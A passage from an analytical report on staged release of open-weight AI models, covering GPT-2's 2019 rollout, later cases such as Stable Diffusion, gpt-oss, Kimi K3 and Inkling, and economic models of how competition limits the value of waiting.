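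| May | 355 million | Share it with partners and hope that research gives enough confidence to publish |
| August | 774 million | Publish it in a few months unless partners' findings or misuse change the plan |
| November | 1.5 billion | Publish it |

The change began before most of the evidence existed. OpenAI was sharing the two largest versions with outside partners in May, and in August it had only preliminary results from those partners. When it published the 355-million-parameter version, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would reproduce the model, what evidence it had of real use, and the demand for beneficial uses. It judged that this version carried substantially less risk than the largest one and that many other groups could already train a similar model.

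### What the partner studies found

Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found articles written with GPT-2. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had chosen some of the samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign probably would, so the result is more relevant to misuse than a test of unedited output would be. OpenAI said the findings made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it announced them along with the release of the 774-million-parameter version.

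Cornell then compared the three larger sizes. Solaiman and colleagues report that each had 200 respondents. On a ten-point scale, the average credibility score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI said in November that the small difference between the two largest versions made it more inclined to publish the largest.

This was a good question because the 774-million version was already public. If the largest version was hardly more convincing, publishing it would add little risk. But 200 people per model may be too few to show that the difference was small. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.2 to 0.6, so the true increase could be nearly as large as the 0.65-point step between the two previous sizes. A credibility score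 also leaves out other reasons an attacker might prefer the largest version, such as having fewer bad drafts to discard.

Researchers at a Middlebury Institute centre studied deliberate misuse by fine-tuning versions of GPT-2 on writing from four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The fine-tuned models could produce propaganda for each. Detection software was not very accurate at identifying this text, though it could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The study showed that extremists could use GPT-2 in this way, but not how many would, or whether machine-written propaganda would win more recruits than propaganda written by people.

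The results on detection were also discouraging. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of text from the largest version, and concluded that it wasn't accurate enough to use alone. In August it had estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. The requirement is so high because most text on the internet came from people when GPT-2 appeared, so even a low error rate would flag many human posts. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 posts are machine-written, and a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of the human ones. It will flag 950 machine-written posts and 4,950 human ones, so only about 16% of the posts it flags will be machine-written. With 99.9% accuracy on both kinds, about 91% will be.

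OpenAI published the detector for other researchers to study, although this also helped attackers who wanted to evade it. Larger models' text was harder to identify, but detectors trained on that text were more accurate and robust. Detection researchers therefore had a reason to want the largest model, and OpenAI said that helping their research was one purpose of the final release.

The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and OpenAI ran its own tests for gender, racial and religious bias. OpenAI described its tests as incomplete and used the findings in a model card, a document describing a model's characteristics and limitations for users. This was useful to people who were going to build on GPT-2, but it had no obvious bearing on whether to publish the largest version.

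OpenAI published the weights even though it had learned that extremists could adapt the model and that software couldn't reliably detect its output. The decision may well have been right, since neither finding proved that the harm would be large. But OpenAI had not announced in August what credibility score, detection rate or amount of misuse would make it stop. Without such a standard, outsiders can't tell whether the results favored release or whether OpenAI would have accepted any likely result.

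### What OpenAI learned from the public versions

OpenAI could have commissioned all of these studies without publishing any weights, because partners had private access to the largest version. But OpenAI had to publish versions of GPT-2 to learn how the general public, including malicious users, would use it.

OpenAI found little misuse of the GPT-2 models it had already released. It saw some people discussing their use for spam and phishing, but found no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat. As the previous section explained, a lack of observed misuse is weak evidence about rare or well-hidden harms. The models already released also had at most about half as many parameters as the one OpenAI was deciding whether to release.

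The public versions were more informative about benefits. In February OpenAI had predicted writing assistants, better chatbots, translation and speech recognition. By July a company called DeepTabNine had used GPT-2 to build a tool that completes code, which wasn't on OpenAI's list. The developer Adam King built a website where anyone could try the models. These projects support the argument that some uses appear only after release, though in this case a smaller version was enough to reveal them.

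The next table separates the findings by how OpenAI could have obtained them.

| Finding | Did it require public weights? |
|---|---|
| The largest version was only slightly more credible than the one before | No, partners could test it privately |
| Extremists could adapt the model | No |
| Detectors caught about 95% of its text | No |
| No strong evidence of misuse | Yes, at least of a smaller version |
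| Unexpected uses, such as completing code | Yes, or broad hosted access |
| Other groups could reproduce the model | No, a published description was enough |

### Outside reproductions

The last of these findings may have mattered most. The day after OpenAI's announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post by the research group fast.ai, predicted that another organisation would need at least a couple of months to replicate GPT-2, which would give people some time to discuss what to do. The post also warned about the effect on small organisations that couldn't afford to train such a model.

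Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, was among the first to try to replicate GPT-2. According to CSET, he announced on Twitter that he had succeeded and would publish his model in defiance of OpenAI. His model had 1.5 billion parameters and he had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but it was much weaker than GPT-2. *Addendum* compares the two on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Leahy's model scored 43.79 on one standard test and 109.47 on another, while GPT-2 scored 18.67 and 8.63. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2. He had made mistakes in his evaluation and discovered how weak the model was only with OpenAI's help.

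A developer needs to check a claim to have reproduced a model before relying on it. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but the number alone doesn't show how good their models were.

A group at Brown University removed most of the doubt that month. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe in *OpenGPT-2* how two master's students with no experience in language modelling trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They adapted published code from Grover, a similar model built by the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Google provided the cloud computing, worth about $50,000. Their model performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tested, and they published its weights.

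OpenAI's delay thus kept a comparable model from the public for about six of the nine months. It lasted that long partly because other developers cooperated. The team behind Grover and the company Hugging Face also adopted staged release, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a version about the size of OpenAI's second release. The Brown students were not deterred by the cost of training, and they chose to publish because they thought it would help people defend against machine-written text.

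### Why OpenAI completed the schedule

By November, other developers had published language models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan anyway to give the AI community a "test case of a full staged release process".

On this account, the final stage was partly a test of staged release itself. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that people building very capable AI would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating some. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, praised the attempt at a careful release but questioned whether GPT-2 had deserved so much fanfare.

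The staged release of a harmless model can still set a valuable precedent. But the precedent's value depends on what later developers learn from it, and they learn less about when to stop from a schedule that continues regardless of events. OpenAI itself published both sizes of its next open language model, gpt-oss, at the same time in 2025.

Nobody appears to have measured the losses from the nine-month delay. The most visible is duplicated work, since the Brown students used $50,000 of computing to recreate a model that OpenAI already had. Researchers who wanted to study the largest version's behaviour had to become partners or wait. In the invented example, the lower-risk developer can wait up to 5.8 months, or about 10.8 months if the public gets a fifth of the benefit, and no harm, in the meantime. Nine months falls between these limits. GPT-2's smaller versions supplied some of the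 benefit, but nobody knows how much.

Clark later reconsidered the decision. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) recounts that Clark drew on a traders' saying that someone can be right about where a market is going and still lose money by being too early. By then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20, and much larger models were freely available. OpenAI may have been right that machine-written text would become a problem, but a nine-month delay in 2019 could do little to prevent harms that arrived years later from other models.

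### When hosted access comes first

In 2022, Stability AI planned a different kind of stage for its image generator Stable Diffusion. The stage was hosted access, which would have let the company watch people use the full model instead of a weaker one. But the weights leaked after 12 days, as described earlier.

A leak limits both what the developer can learn from a stage and what it can do with the knowledge. Suppose a dangerous model would cause one detectable incident a month on average. A 30-day stage has a power of 63%, but one cut short by a leak after 12 days has a power of only 33%, slightly too low to justify release in the higher-risk case. After the leak, that calculation hardly matters, because the developer can no longer keep the weights private. A warning on the thirteenth day could still help people prepare for misuse.

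We therefore can't learn from Stable Diffusion what Stability AI would have done with the results of a complete stage. But the case shows that a developer should treat the planned length of a stage as a maximum. If the weights have to leave its own computers during testing, the developer should expect to learn less than the schedule suggests.

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI followed a similar sequence in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It announced the model and opened hosted access on July 16, then published the weights on July 27. Commey compares these 11 days with the 264 days OpenAI took to release the full GPT-2 model.

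Eleven days of public use can reveal common problems, such as safeguard failures or quick misuse by amateurs. The Anthropic cases in the previous section suggest that a fast cyberattack could happen in that time, but a slow biological project would take much longer. The dates don't establish that Moonshot was looking for any of these problems, or that a bad result would have stopped it. Developers also have commercial reasons to open a hosted service first, such as signing up paying customers before other companies can host the model. Unless a developer explains what it was testing, an interval between hosting the model and publishing its weights shows that publication was delayed, but not necessarily that anything learned in the interval could have changed the developer's decision.

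The wait probably made little difference to most users. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run K3, so a small hospital couldn't have run the model on July 16 even if the weights had been available. Companies with that much hardware had to wait 11 days, and everyone else could use the hosted version meanwhile. The hardware requirement also slowed misuse by people who wanted a private copy, so fewer people could run the model at first than its public availability suggests.

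### Testing the full model in private

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in 2025 to run more safety tests. The public got neither a weaker version nor hosted access in the meantime, and OpenAI released the weights on the day it announced the model, so the delay did not make this a staged release.

Commey notes that the tests included adversarial fine-tuning, in which the developer retrains its own model for dangerous tasks, as an attacker might, and measures what the altered model can do. Unlike watching for misuse, this doesn't depend on attackers revealing themselves. But the result depends on how well the developer retrains the model, and attackers will have years to improve on that attempt with better tools.

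OpenAI then approved the release, partly because gpt-oss was weaker than its closed models. But a weaker model can still add more risk than a hosted one when its weights are public. The larger gpt-oss model nearly matched OpenAI's best closed model on the biological test mentioned earlier, and anyone could run it without OpenAI's monitoring. It needs a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller version needs only 16 gigabytes, so far more people could use these models privately than could use Kimi K3.

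Thinking Machines described its private testing in more detail when it published Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026. Neither was among the most capable models available, so the company mainly wanted to know whether releasing their weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether the models would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use, for example because they accept images and sound or are easy to customise.

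The company's staff tested the models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and of cyberattacks, and checked whether the models could apply it in realistic settings. They also tested the models on direct requests for harmful content and on tasks that used software tools. Another set of tests paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. The pairs matter because a model that refused everything would look safe on the harmful prompts alone. In each group of tests, the models performed in line with other open-weight models.

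Four outside organisations also had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out abilities related to weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case capabilities. It concluded from the results that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that posed by existing open models.

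This conclusion is about marginal risk, so it is only as reassuring as the models Thinking Machines used for comparison. The company was also judging its own product. Outside testers reduce that problem, but the developer still decides how their findings affect the release.

Early access for testers could count as a very small stage, since a few outsiders get the model first. These testers were trying to make the model fail, though, which ordinary users and partners do much less often. Four capable teams can examine a rare danger that thousands of casual users would never encounter, but they can't tell the developer how many people will attempt misuse, what new products people will build or how long others will take to catch up.

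The table compares the five cases on the questions that matter for the value of a stage.

| Release | Main uncertainty | What the wait provided | What happened to the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Whether larger versions would write more convincing disinformation | Mostly private studies, with some evidence from public use of smaller versions | OpenAI moved from withholding to publication |
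| Stable Diffusion | How people would use the full image generator | 12 days of hosted use | The leak overtook the plan |
| gpt-oss | What an attacker could do after retraining it | Private adversarial tests | OpenAI postponed it, then published |
| Kimi K3 | Unclear | 11 days of hosted use | Moonshot published |
| Inkling | Whether it added risk beyond existing open models | Private tests by staff and four outside organisations | Thinking Machines published |

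### Whether a stage has ever stopped a release

None of these cases shows a developer planning to publish weights, learning something during a stage and then withholding them. OpenAI did the opposite with GPT-2, withholding the largest version at first and publishing it at the end of the staged release. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a stage makes release more likely if the developer would otherwise have withheld the model.

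Leahy came closest to a reversal when he announced that he would publish his copy of GPT-2 and then decided not to. His model was weak, but he wrote in *Addendum* that its power hardly affected his argument, and that even a weak model might give someone a shortcut to a stronger one. He credited the people who had argued with him after his announcement. Waiting let him hear their objections while he could still withhold the weights.

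Leahy was one person with no customers, investors or launch date, so he could easily change his mind. A company that has promised weights to the public will find that harder. His case still suggests that a developer should announce a release some time before making it, because outsiders may offer arguments as well as test results.

The absence of reversals is weak evidence that stages can't stop releases, because only GPT-2 and Kimi K3 went through a public stage without a leak. In the invented lower-risk case, a stage with 50% power stops 9.5% of releases, so two such stages would both end in publication 82% of the time. Even if these two models were a random sample, their publication would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a reversal rate of up to 78%.

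### Releases that nobody hears about

The known staged releases almost certainly aren't a random sample. When a developer publishes weights, the release is public, and the developer usually writes about its testing. A developer that finds a danger and drops the model may never mention it, perhaps out of embarrassment or to avoid telling attackers what such a model can do. Or it may retrain the model to remove the dangerous ability and publish the new version, so that the public sees an ordinary release.

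Suppose 100 developers each run the stage from the lower-risk case. On average, 9.5 of them withhold their models and 90.5 publish. If every published model receives public attention but only one in five of the withheld ones does, an observer will count about 92 cases, of which about 2% are reversals, compared with a true rate of 9.5%.

Harm from a mistaken release can also go unrecorded, because victims may never learn which model an attacker used. If someone ran a successful phishing campaign with GPT-2 in 2020, any later assessment of OpenAI's decision to publish the model would probably omit the campaign.

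Most of what we know about these stages also comes from the developers. OpenAI chose its partners, and we know how the partners' findings affected the decision mainly from OpenAI's own announcements. Thinking Machines wants people to accept open models and sells a service for customising them. A company naturally prefers to describe a careful process that led to the release it wanted, though this doesn't make its findings false.

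Announced plans also complicate the count of staged releases. Mistral previewed Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 and planned to release the weights later, but this counts as a completed staged release only once the weights are confirmed to have followed. Observers who count plans as releases will miss the cases in which a developer changed its mind.

Medical researchers partly address the same problem by registering trials before they begin, so that others can notice when results fail to appear. Before each stage, a developer could similarly publish a dated statement naming the tests, the results that would stop the release, and the day it will report back.

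## How soon rivals end the value of waiting

Two students put a comparable model on the internet before OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2. Today's developers have to expect companies with far larger budgets to do the same.

When a rival releases first, a waiting developer loses the advantage of being first, because people who would have built products on the developer's model build them on the rival's. Waiting also prevents less misuse, because anyone who wants to misuse the capability can download it from the rival.

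The first effect is mostly a loss to the company, because the public gets a comparable model either way and may not care who supplied it. The second matters to everyone, because withholding the weights no longer prevents much harm. A developer that wants to shorten a stage because of competition should therefore say which effect it is concerned about.

### A rival in the running example

So far the effects of release have faded by 10% a month. Suppose instead that they stay constant until a rival publishes a comparable model, and that from then on the lower-risk developer's own decision makes no difference, good or bad. The rival arrives after four months on average, and the chance that it publishes in the coming week is the same however long the developer has already waited. The chance that no rival has published after t months is e^(−t ÷ 4), so:

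value of the stage = 55.5 × e^(−t ÷ 4)

Immediate release is worth 30 points. Running the stage first is worth the same if it takes about 2.5 months, so the developer should run it only if it takes less time than that. By 2.5 months, there is a 46% chance that the rival has already published.

The limit is always about 0.62 times the rival's average arrival time.

| Average time until a comparable rival release | Longest stage worth waiting for | Gain from a one-month stage |
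|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 months | 3.7 |
| 4 months | 2.5 months | 13.2 |
| 6 months | 3.7 months | 17.0 |
| 12 months | 7.4 months | 21.1 |

A 10% monthly chance of losing everything has the same average effect as a 10% monthly fade, so the earlier limit of 5.8 months also applies to a rival that arrives after 9.5 months on average. Newer models were one reason for the fade, so adding the rival to it would count some of the competition twice. If the fade came entirely from other causes and continued alongside a rival that arrives after four months on average, the limit would be only 1.7 months.

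Several slow rivals can be as threatening as one fast one. Commey adds up the rates at which an actor might obtain a substitute through different routes, and the same method works for competitors. If three rivals would each take a year on average to release a substitute, and they act independently, the first release comes after four months on average. But developers who read the same research and watch one another's launches may publish in clusters, with long gaps in between.

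The limit also depends on how much good or harm the developer's model could still do after the rival's release. Suppose it would still add 20 points if it was safe, perhaps because it handles some languages better, and would do no further harm if it was dangerous. Releasing second would then be worth 18 points on average, and the limit would rise from 2.5 months to about 4.6. If instead the model would add no further benefit but could still do harm, the developer would keep its weights private, which is worth 0, and the limit would stay at 2.5 months.

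The higher-risk developer has no such limit because it withholds the weights by default. The rival still reduces the value of a three-month stage from 16 points to about 7.6.

Economists commonly model competition either as a random event that suddenly removes the profit, as here, or as a steady cost of waiting. According to *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, both methods favour earlier investment, but neither explains why competitors enter when they do. When a rival enters may depend on what the developer does, and representing that requires a model with at least two decision makers.

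### Why competitors move early

Preemption means acting early because a rival who moves first would take much of the gain. The standard analysis is *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985). In its model, two firms can each adopt a new technology, and adoption becomes more profitable over time, for example because the technology gets cheaper. A firm with no competitor would wait for the best moment, but two competing firms would each like to adopt just before the other. Both expect this, so the adoption date moves earlier and earlier.

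The threat of preemption pushes the first firm's entry earlier until leading is worth no more than following. At any earlier date, a firm would rather let its rival go first and follow later under better conditions. The leader and the follower therefore earn equal profits. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, explain that the leader enters much earlier than a monopolist would, which uses up the whole advantage of leading.

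Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from moving first is small enough, both firms can avoid a race and adopt late, at the time that is best for them jointly.

Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, added uncertainty about future profits. Under the Dixit and Pindyck rule, a lone firm should wait to invest until the benefit is well above the cost. Grenadier found that competition "drastically erodes" the value of the option to wait, and that competing firms invest when the benefit barely exceeds the cost. For a developer of open weights, this would mean publishing any model whose risk was just below the decision threshold of 14.3%, without running a stage first.

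Even when competition ends the value of waiting for a firm, the public may still gain a great deal from finding out whether the models are dangerous. Two developers could each respond sensibly to competition by skipping a useful test because the other might publish first, which would leave the public with two untested models.

### A model of AI releases

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), an unreviewed preprint marked "preliminary and incomplete", applies preemption to AI companies. In it, two companies develop models that get better and safer with time. Each chooses when to release, and the first to do so gets a larger share of the market because customers find it inconvenient to switch. Neither company pays for the harm its model does to others.

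In Qi's numerical example, a model's quality after t periods of development is 1 − e^(−t), so it rises quickly at first and then levels off near 1. Profits lose value at a rate of 0.1 per period, and the first company to release gets 70% of the market. Profit is therefore:

profit = market share × (1 − e^(−t)) × e^(−0.1t)

A company with no competitor should keep working as long as quality is improving by more than 10% per period. Improvement slows to that rate after about 2.4 periods, when quality has reached 91% of its maximum.

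With a competitor, releasing first at 2.4 periods would earn 0.50 and releasing second would earn 0.21, so each company tries to release before the other. The first release therefore comes at about 0.38 periods, when the leader also earns only 0.21. Competition cuts development time by more than four fifths, and the leader releases a model that has reached about 32% of its maximum quality.

This result depends heavily on the first company's share. The next table repeats the calculation for other shares and leaves everything else unchanged.

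| Market share of the first to release | Time of first release | Quality at release |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.40 | 91% |
| 55% | 1.05 | 65% |
| 60% | 0.72 | 51% |
| 70% | 0.38 | 32% |
| 90% | 0.08 | 8% |

Even a 55% share cuts the wait by more than half. The share may be lower for open weights than for hosted models, because many companies can host the same open model and customers can easily switch between hosts. Nobody has measured the share, so the 0.38 illustrates how strong preemption can be. The paper also doesn't specify how long a period lasts.

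The model doesn't support Qi's claim that both companies release at 0.38. If they did, they would split the market and earn about 0.15 each, and either could earn 0.21 by waiting until 2.4 instead. As in Fudenberg and Tirole's game, one company should release early and the other much later. Qi treats clusters of releases as evidence for the model, such as when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released four leading models within about two weeks in November 2025. Competition may well cause such clusters, but this version of the game doesn't predict them.

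Qi also concludes that more competitors mean earlier releases. If there were three companies and the two followers split the remaining 30%, the first release would come at about 0.17 periods. However, Fudenberg and Tirole's equal-profit result does not generally hold in games with more than two firms, and Smirnov and Wait cite research in which adding firms sometimes lengthens the delay. A regulator therefore shouldn't conclude from Qi's result that a market with fewer AI companies would be safer.

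Two extensions concern staged release and open weights more directly. In the first, a company can release narrowly, learn about the risks and then expand. Qi expects fewer and shorter stages when the first company gets a larger share, because each stage delays the full launch. Qi only sketches the proof. In the second, a company that is behind can publish its weights to make the leader's product less distinctive. It gives up direct revenue but may profit from its other businesses. Qi explains Meta's decision to publish Llama this way. A trailing company may therefore publish sooner than one would expect from its direct revenue alone.

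Qi's companies delay release to improve an unfinished model, whereas the developer in the running example has a finished model and waits to learn whether it is dangerous. In Qi's account, more development also makes every model safer, although a more capable model may be more useful to an attacker.

### Whether a compulsory delay backfires

Qi claims that a compulsory waiting period makes AI models worse. Qi considers a government rule that requires companies to announce that a model is ready and then wait before releasing it, and assumes that development stops at the announcement, as a drug company can't change a medicine while the regulator reviews it. Companies would then race to announce rather than to release. Under Qi's assumptions, with a delay of 0.19 periods, they announce at 0.19 and release at 0.38, the same time as without the delay, but the model is at 17% of its maximum quality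 instead of 32%.

The paper's mathematics doesn't lead to this result. A compulsory delay postpones the leader's and the follower's profits by the same amount, so it reduces both by the same percentage. Leading therefore becomes as good as following at the same moment as before, and the companies should still announce at 0.38. They would release at about 0.57, with the same quality as without the delay. In Qi's example the early release does more harm than good, so postponing it would improve matters slightly.

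A delay could still backfire in other circumstances, for example if customers committed to a model as soon as a company announced it. Qi accepts that the claim depends on the freeze, and that a delay could improve models if companies kept working on them. The paper mentions that China requires companies to submit AI services for assessment before launch, but offers no evidence that this has made Chinese models worse.

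Testers need the model frozen during each stage, because a result for last month's version may not apply to this month's. But the developer then can't fix the faults they find until the stage ends, and fixing them requires another round of testing, which gives a rival more time to arrive.

### How far open models lag behind

To apply this analysis, a developer needs to know how soon a comparable model is likely to appear. The best available measurements compare open-weight models with the leading closed models.

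Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the leading models. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better, using a capability index that combines many benchmarks. The average rises to six months if an open model counts as having caught up only when its estimated score is higher. Epoch AI had earlier found an average gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

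Epoch AI warns that the real gap between open and closed models may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Companies with closed models also don't always release their best ones, so the comparison may leave out the most capable models.

A forum post, *How far behind are open models*, supports the first warning. It uses about 110 comparisons from 17 benchmarks, each measuring the months between the first closed model to reach a given score and the first open model to do so. OpenAI's o1-preview reached several of these scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached the same ones 4.3 months later. At the time of the post, the gap was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be slightly too high, because some testers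 ran the open models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can reduce scores.

In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at cyberattacks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The tests included individual hacking tasks and attacks on simulated networks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI is concerned that defenders now have less time to prepare before a new ability becomes freely available. But the finding covers one field and rests on two recent open models, and a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one that people are monitoring.

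These studies disagree about the trend. AISI found a shrinking gap in hacking, while the forum post found the overall gap had grown since January 2025. Both may be right, since open developers can catch up faster in one skill than in others. On Epoch AI's test of understanding furniture assembly from photographs, open models were about seven months behind. A developer worried about a particular danger should therefore use the lag for that danger, if anyone has measured it.

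### Why the lag is not a forecast

These lags don't measure the rival's average arrival time, which is what the running example needs. If they did, a lag of four months would allow a stage of up to 2.5 months, and a lag of ten months would allow about 6.2.

When an open model matches a closed model from four months ago, the lag shows how quickly open developers reached that older level, but not when they will reach the level of today's best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 60 on the same index, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't measure how long an open model would need to get from 51 to 60.

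The lag also leaves out competition between open developers. A developer preparing to publish weights often has a model that is already behind the closed leaders, and its nearest rival may be another open developer with a similar model almost ready. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3.2, released on December 1, 2025, scored 146.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released 57 days later on January 27, scored 148.2. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so the two models were roughly equal. If two months were the average interval between such releases, the lower-risk developer could wait only about 1.2 months. One pair can't establish an average, but it shows that an open rival can release a comparable model in half the lag.

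Even a developer at the frontier can't count on rivals taking the average time to catch up. According to The Wire China (2026), Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only 37 days after Anthropic first released Fable 5, and within a day K3 had replaced Fable 5 at the top of a popular ranking for web-page coding. K3 may have been much further behind at other tasks, but a developer whose advantage was in that kind of coding would have lost it in little more than a month.

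Finally, the lag measures what open developers can do, but a rival that has built a model may withhold its weights for safety or to earn money from hosting. It may also publish an unusually strong model early to attract attention.

A developer can forecast better by listing the companies likely to have a comparable model, checking how often each publishes weights, and revising the estimate whenever one of them announces something. Once a rival has promised weights on a particular date, it is no longer useful to assume a constant chance of release. Suppose the lower-risk developer knows that a rival will publish in exactly four months, and that the effects of its own release build up evenly until then. It can wait only about 1.8 months for its stage, because every week of testing shortens the period in which its release would make a difference.

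### Learning from a rival's release

A rival's release can also help the developer that is still waiting. If the two models are similar, the developer can learn about its own model by watching what people do with the rival's weights, without publishing anything.

The information is valuable only if the developer's own decision still matters afterwards. Suppose the rival's release reveals for certain whether both models are dangerous, and the developer's later release would keep half of its original benefits and harms. Publishing only if the models prove safe would then be worth 45 points, compared with 30 for publishing at once. Ignoring any other loss from delay, the developer does better to let the rival go first if the developer's release would keep more than a third of its original effect. If the rival's release is only as informative as the stage with 50% power and 5% false warnings,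 the developer's release would have to keep more than 54%.

The more alike the two models are, the more the developer can learn from the rival's release, but the less difference its own release will make. The information is most useful when the models share a danger but serve different people, such as two models with the same hacking ability and different languages. The developer also needs time to see what happens, because serious misuse may take months to come to light. If the rival's model turns out to be dangerous, the developer learns this through harm to the public.

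Being second can have commercial advantages too. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022), in *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, study two firms that can enter a new market, where the second pays less because it learns from the first one's mistakes. They mention Zantac, an ulcer drug that succeeded as a later entrant. Each firm hopes the other will go first, so both wait too long, which is the opposite of a race. In the version where the firms behave identically, once the market is profitable enough, each enters at random at this rate:

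entry rate = (current profit − interest on the entry cost) ÷ saving from going second

If the saving doubles, each firm becomes half as likely to enter in a given week.

The first developer to publish weights with a new and dangerous ability may face similar disadvantages. It attracts the first criticism, finds out how regulators react and shows others which safeguards fail. Whether these disadvantages outweigh the customers and attention it gains probably varies from model to model. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2023), a later version of the theory, includes both kinds of advantage and finds that firms may race at some levels of demand and hold back at others. So a developer shouldn't assume that every competitor is in a hurry to release.

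### Waiting together

Developers who are racing could all do better by agreeing to wait. In Qi's example, two companies that both release at 2.4 periods earn 0.36 each, compared with 0.21 each if they race. Their customers also get better and safer models. But a company that broke the agreement by releasing just before the agreed date would earn 0.50. Qi finds that voluntary commitments work only if others can see and punish violations.

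Violations of an agreement on open weights are easy to detect because anyone can check whether the files are online. Punishment is harder to arrange because no penalty can bring the weights back, so the threat has to be strong enough to prevent publication. Companies outside the agreement, some of them in other countries, may also publish.

An agreement can help even if some developers don't join. If it covered enough developers to halve the rate of comparable releases, the average wait for a rival would rise from four months to eight, and the lower-risk developer could run a stage of up to 4.9 months instead of 2.5. However, the developers who refuse to join may also be the least careful.

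A law can replace the agreement. Qi prefers a minimum standard that every model must meet before release, because no company can then gain by releasing an inferior model sooner. In the numerical example, the best standard would delay release until 2.64 periods, slightly longer than a company without rivals would wait, because that company ignores harm to others. Such a standard is hard to write. Qi notes that European standards bodies have repeatedly missed deadlines for the technical rules under the EU's AI Act, and that a vague standard may do no more than delay release.

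Competitors sometimes wait even when no agreement or law requires it. Fudenberg and Tirole identified one such case, in which moving first gains little. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* finds another, in which two firms buying capacity in a growing market both invest at the best date for society if demand is volatile enough. Demand for AI models is hard to predict, too. But the paper's analysis does not include misuse, so its best date does not account for the harm a release might do to victims.

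### Whether restraint spreads

There is little evidence that one developer's caution persuades others to be cautious. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, several other developers held back similar models, but the Brown University students published theirs anyway.

More recent events show competition weakening restraint. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development or delay release if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Qi recounts that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals kept going. In December 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared a "Code Red" after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and moved staff from other projects to respond faster.

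Qi presents these events as confirmation of the model, but they are a handful of cases chosen after the fact. OpenAI's reaction suggests that one company's release can hurry another. A delay may still slow rivals, since they might have gone even faster if the company had released sooner. Anthropic's change of policy reflects what the company believed about its rivals, and it had a commercial interest in believing it. A better test would compare rivals' planned release dates before and after a developer announces a delay, but companies rarely publish those plans.

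In the running example, the developer's restraint would have to slow its rivals considerably to matter. If they took five months on average instead of four, the longest worthwhile stage would grow from 2.5 months to about 3.1, allowing a few more weeks of testing. For a five-month stage to be worthwhile, the developer would have to persuade its rivals to wait twice as long as they otherwise would.

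## How many stages are worth their delay

A developer that finishes one stage without a warning can publish the weights or run another stage. The next stage may take just as long, but it has less risk left to remove.

### Repeating the same stage

Suppose the lower-risk developer can repeat the stage with 50% power and 5% false warnings as often as it likes. The stages are independent given the model's true state, so a dangerous model that has passed one stage still has a 50% chance of producing a warning in the next. The developer withholds the weights after any warning and publishes them if every stage is clean. Leaving out delay, a plan of n stages is worth:

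value = 90 × 0.95^n − 60 × 0.5^n

The 90 points are the average benefit from a safe release, and the 60 points are the average harm from a dangerous one. Each stage stops 5% of the remaining safe releases and half of the remaining dangerous ones.

| Stages | Benefit from safe releases | Harm from dangerous releases | Value | Gain from the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 30.0 | |
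| 1 | 85.5 | 30.0 | 55.5 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 81.2 | 15.0 | 66.2 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 77.2 | 7.5 | 69.7 | 3.4 |
| 4 (result ignored) | 77.2 | 7.5 | 69.7 | 0 |

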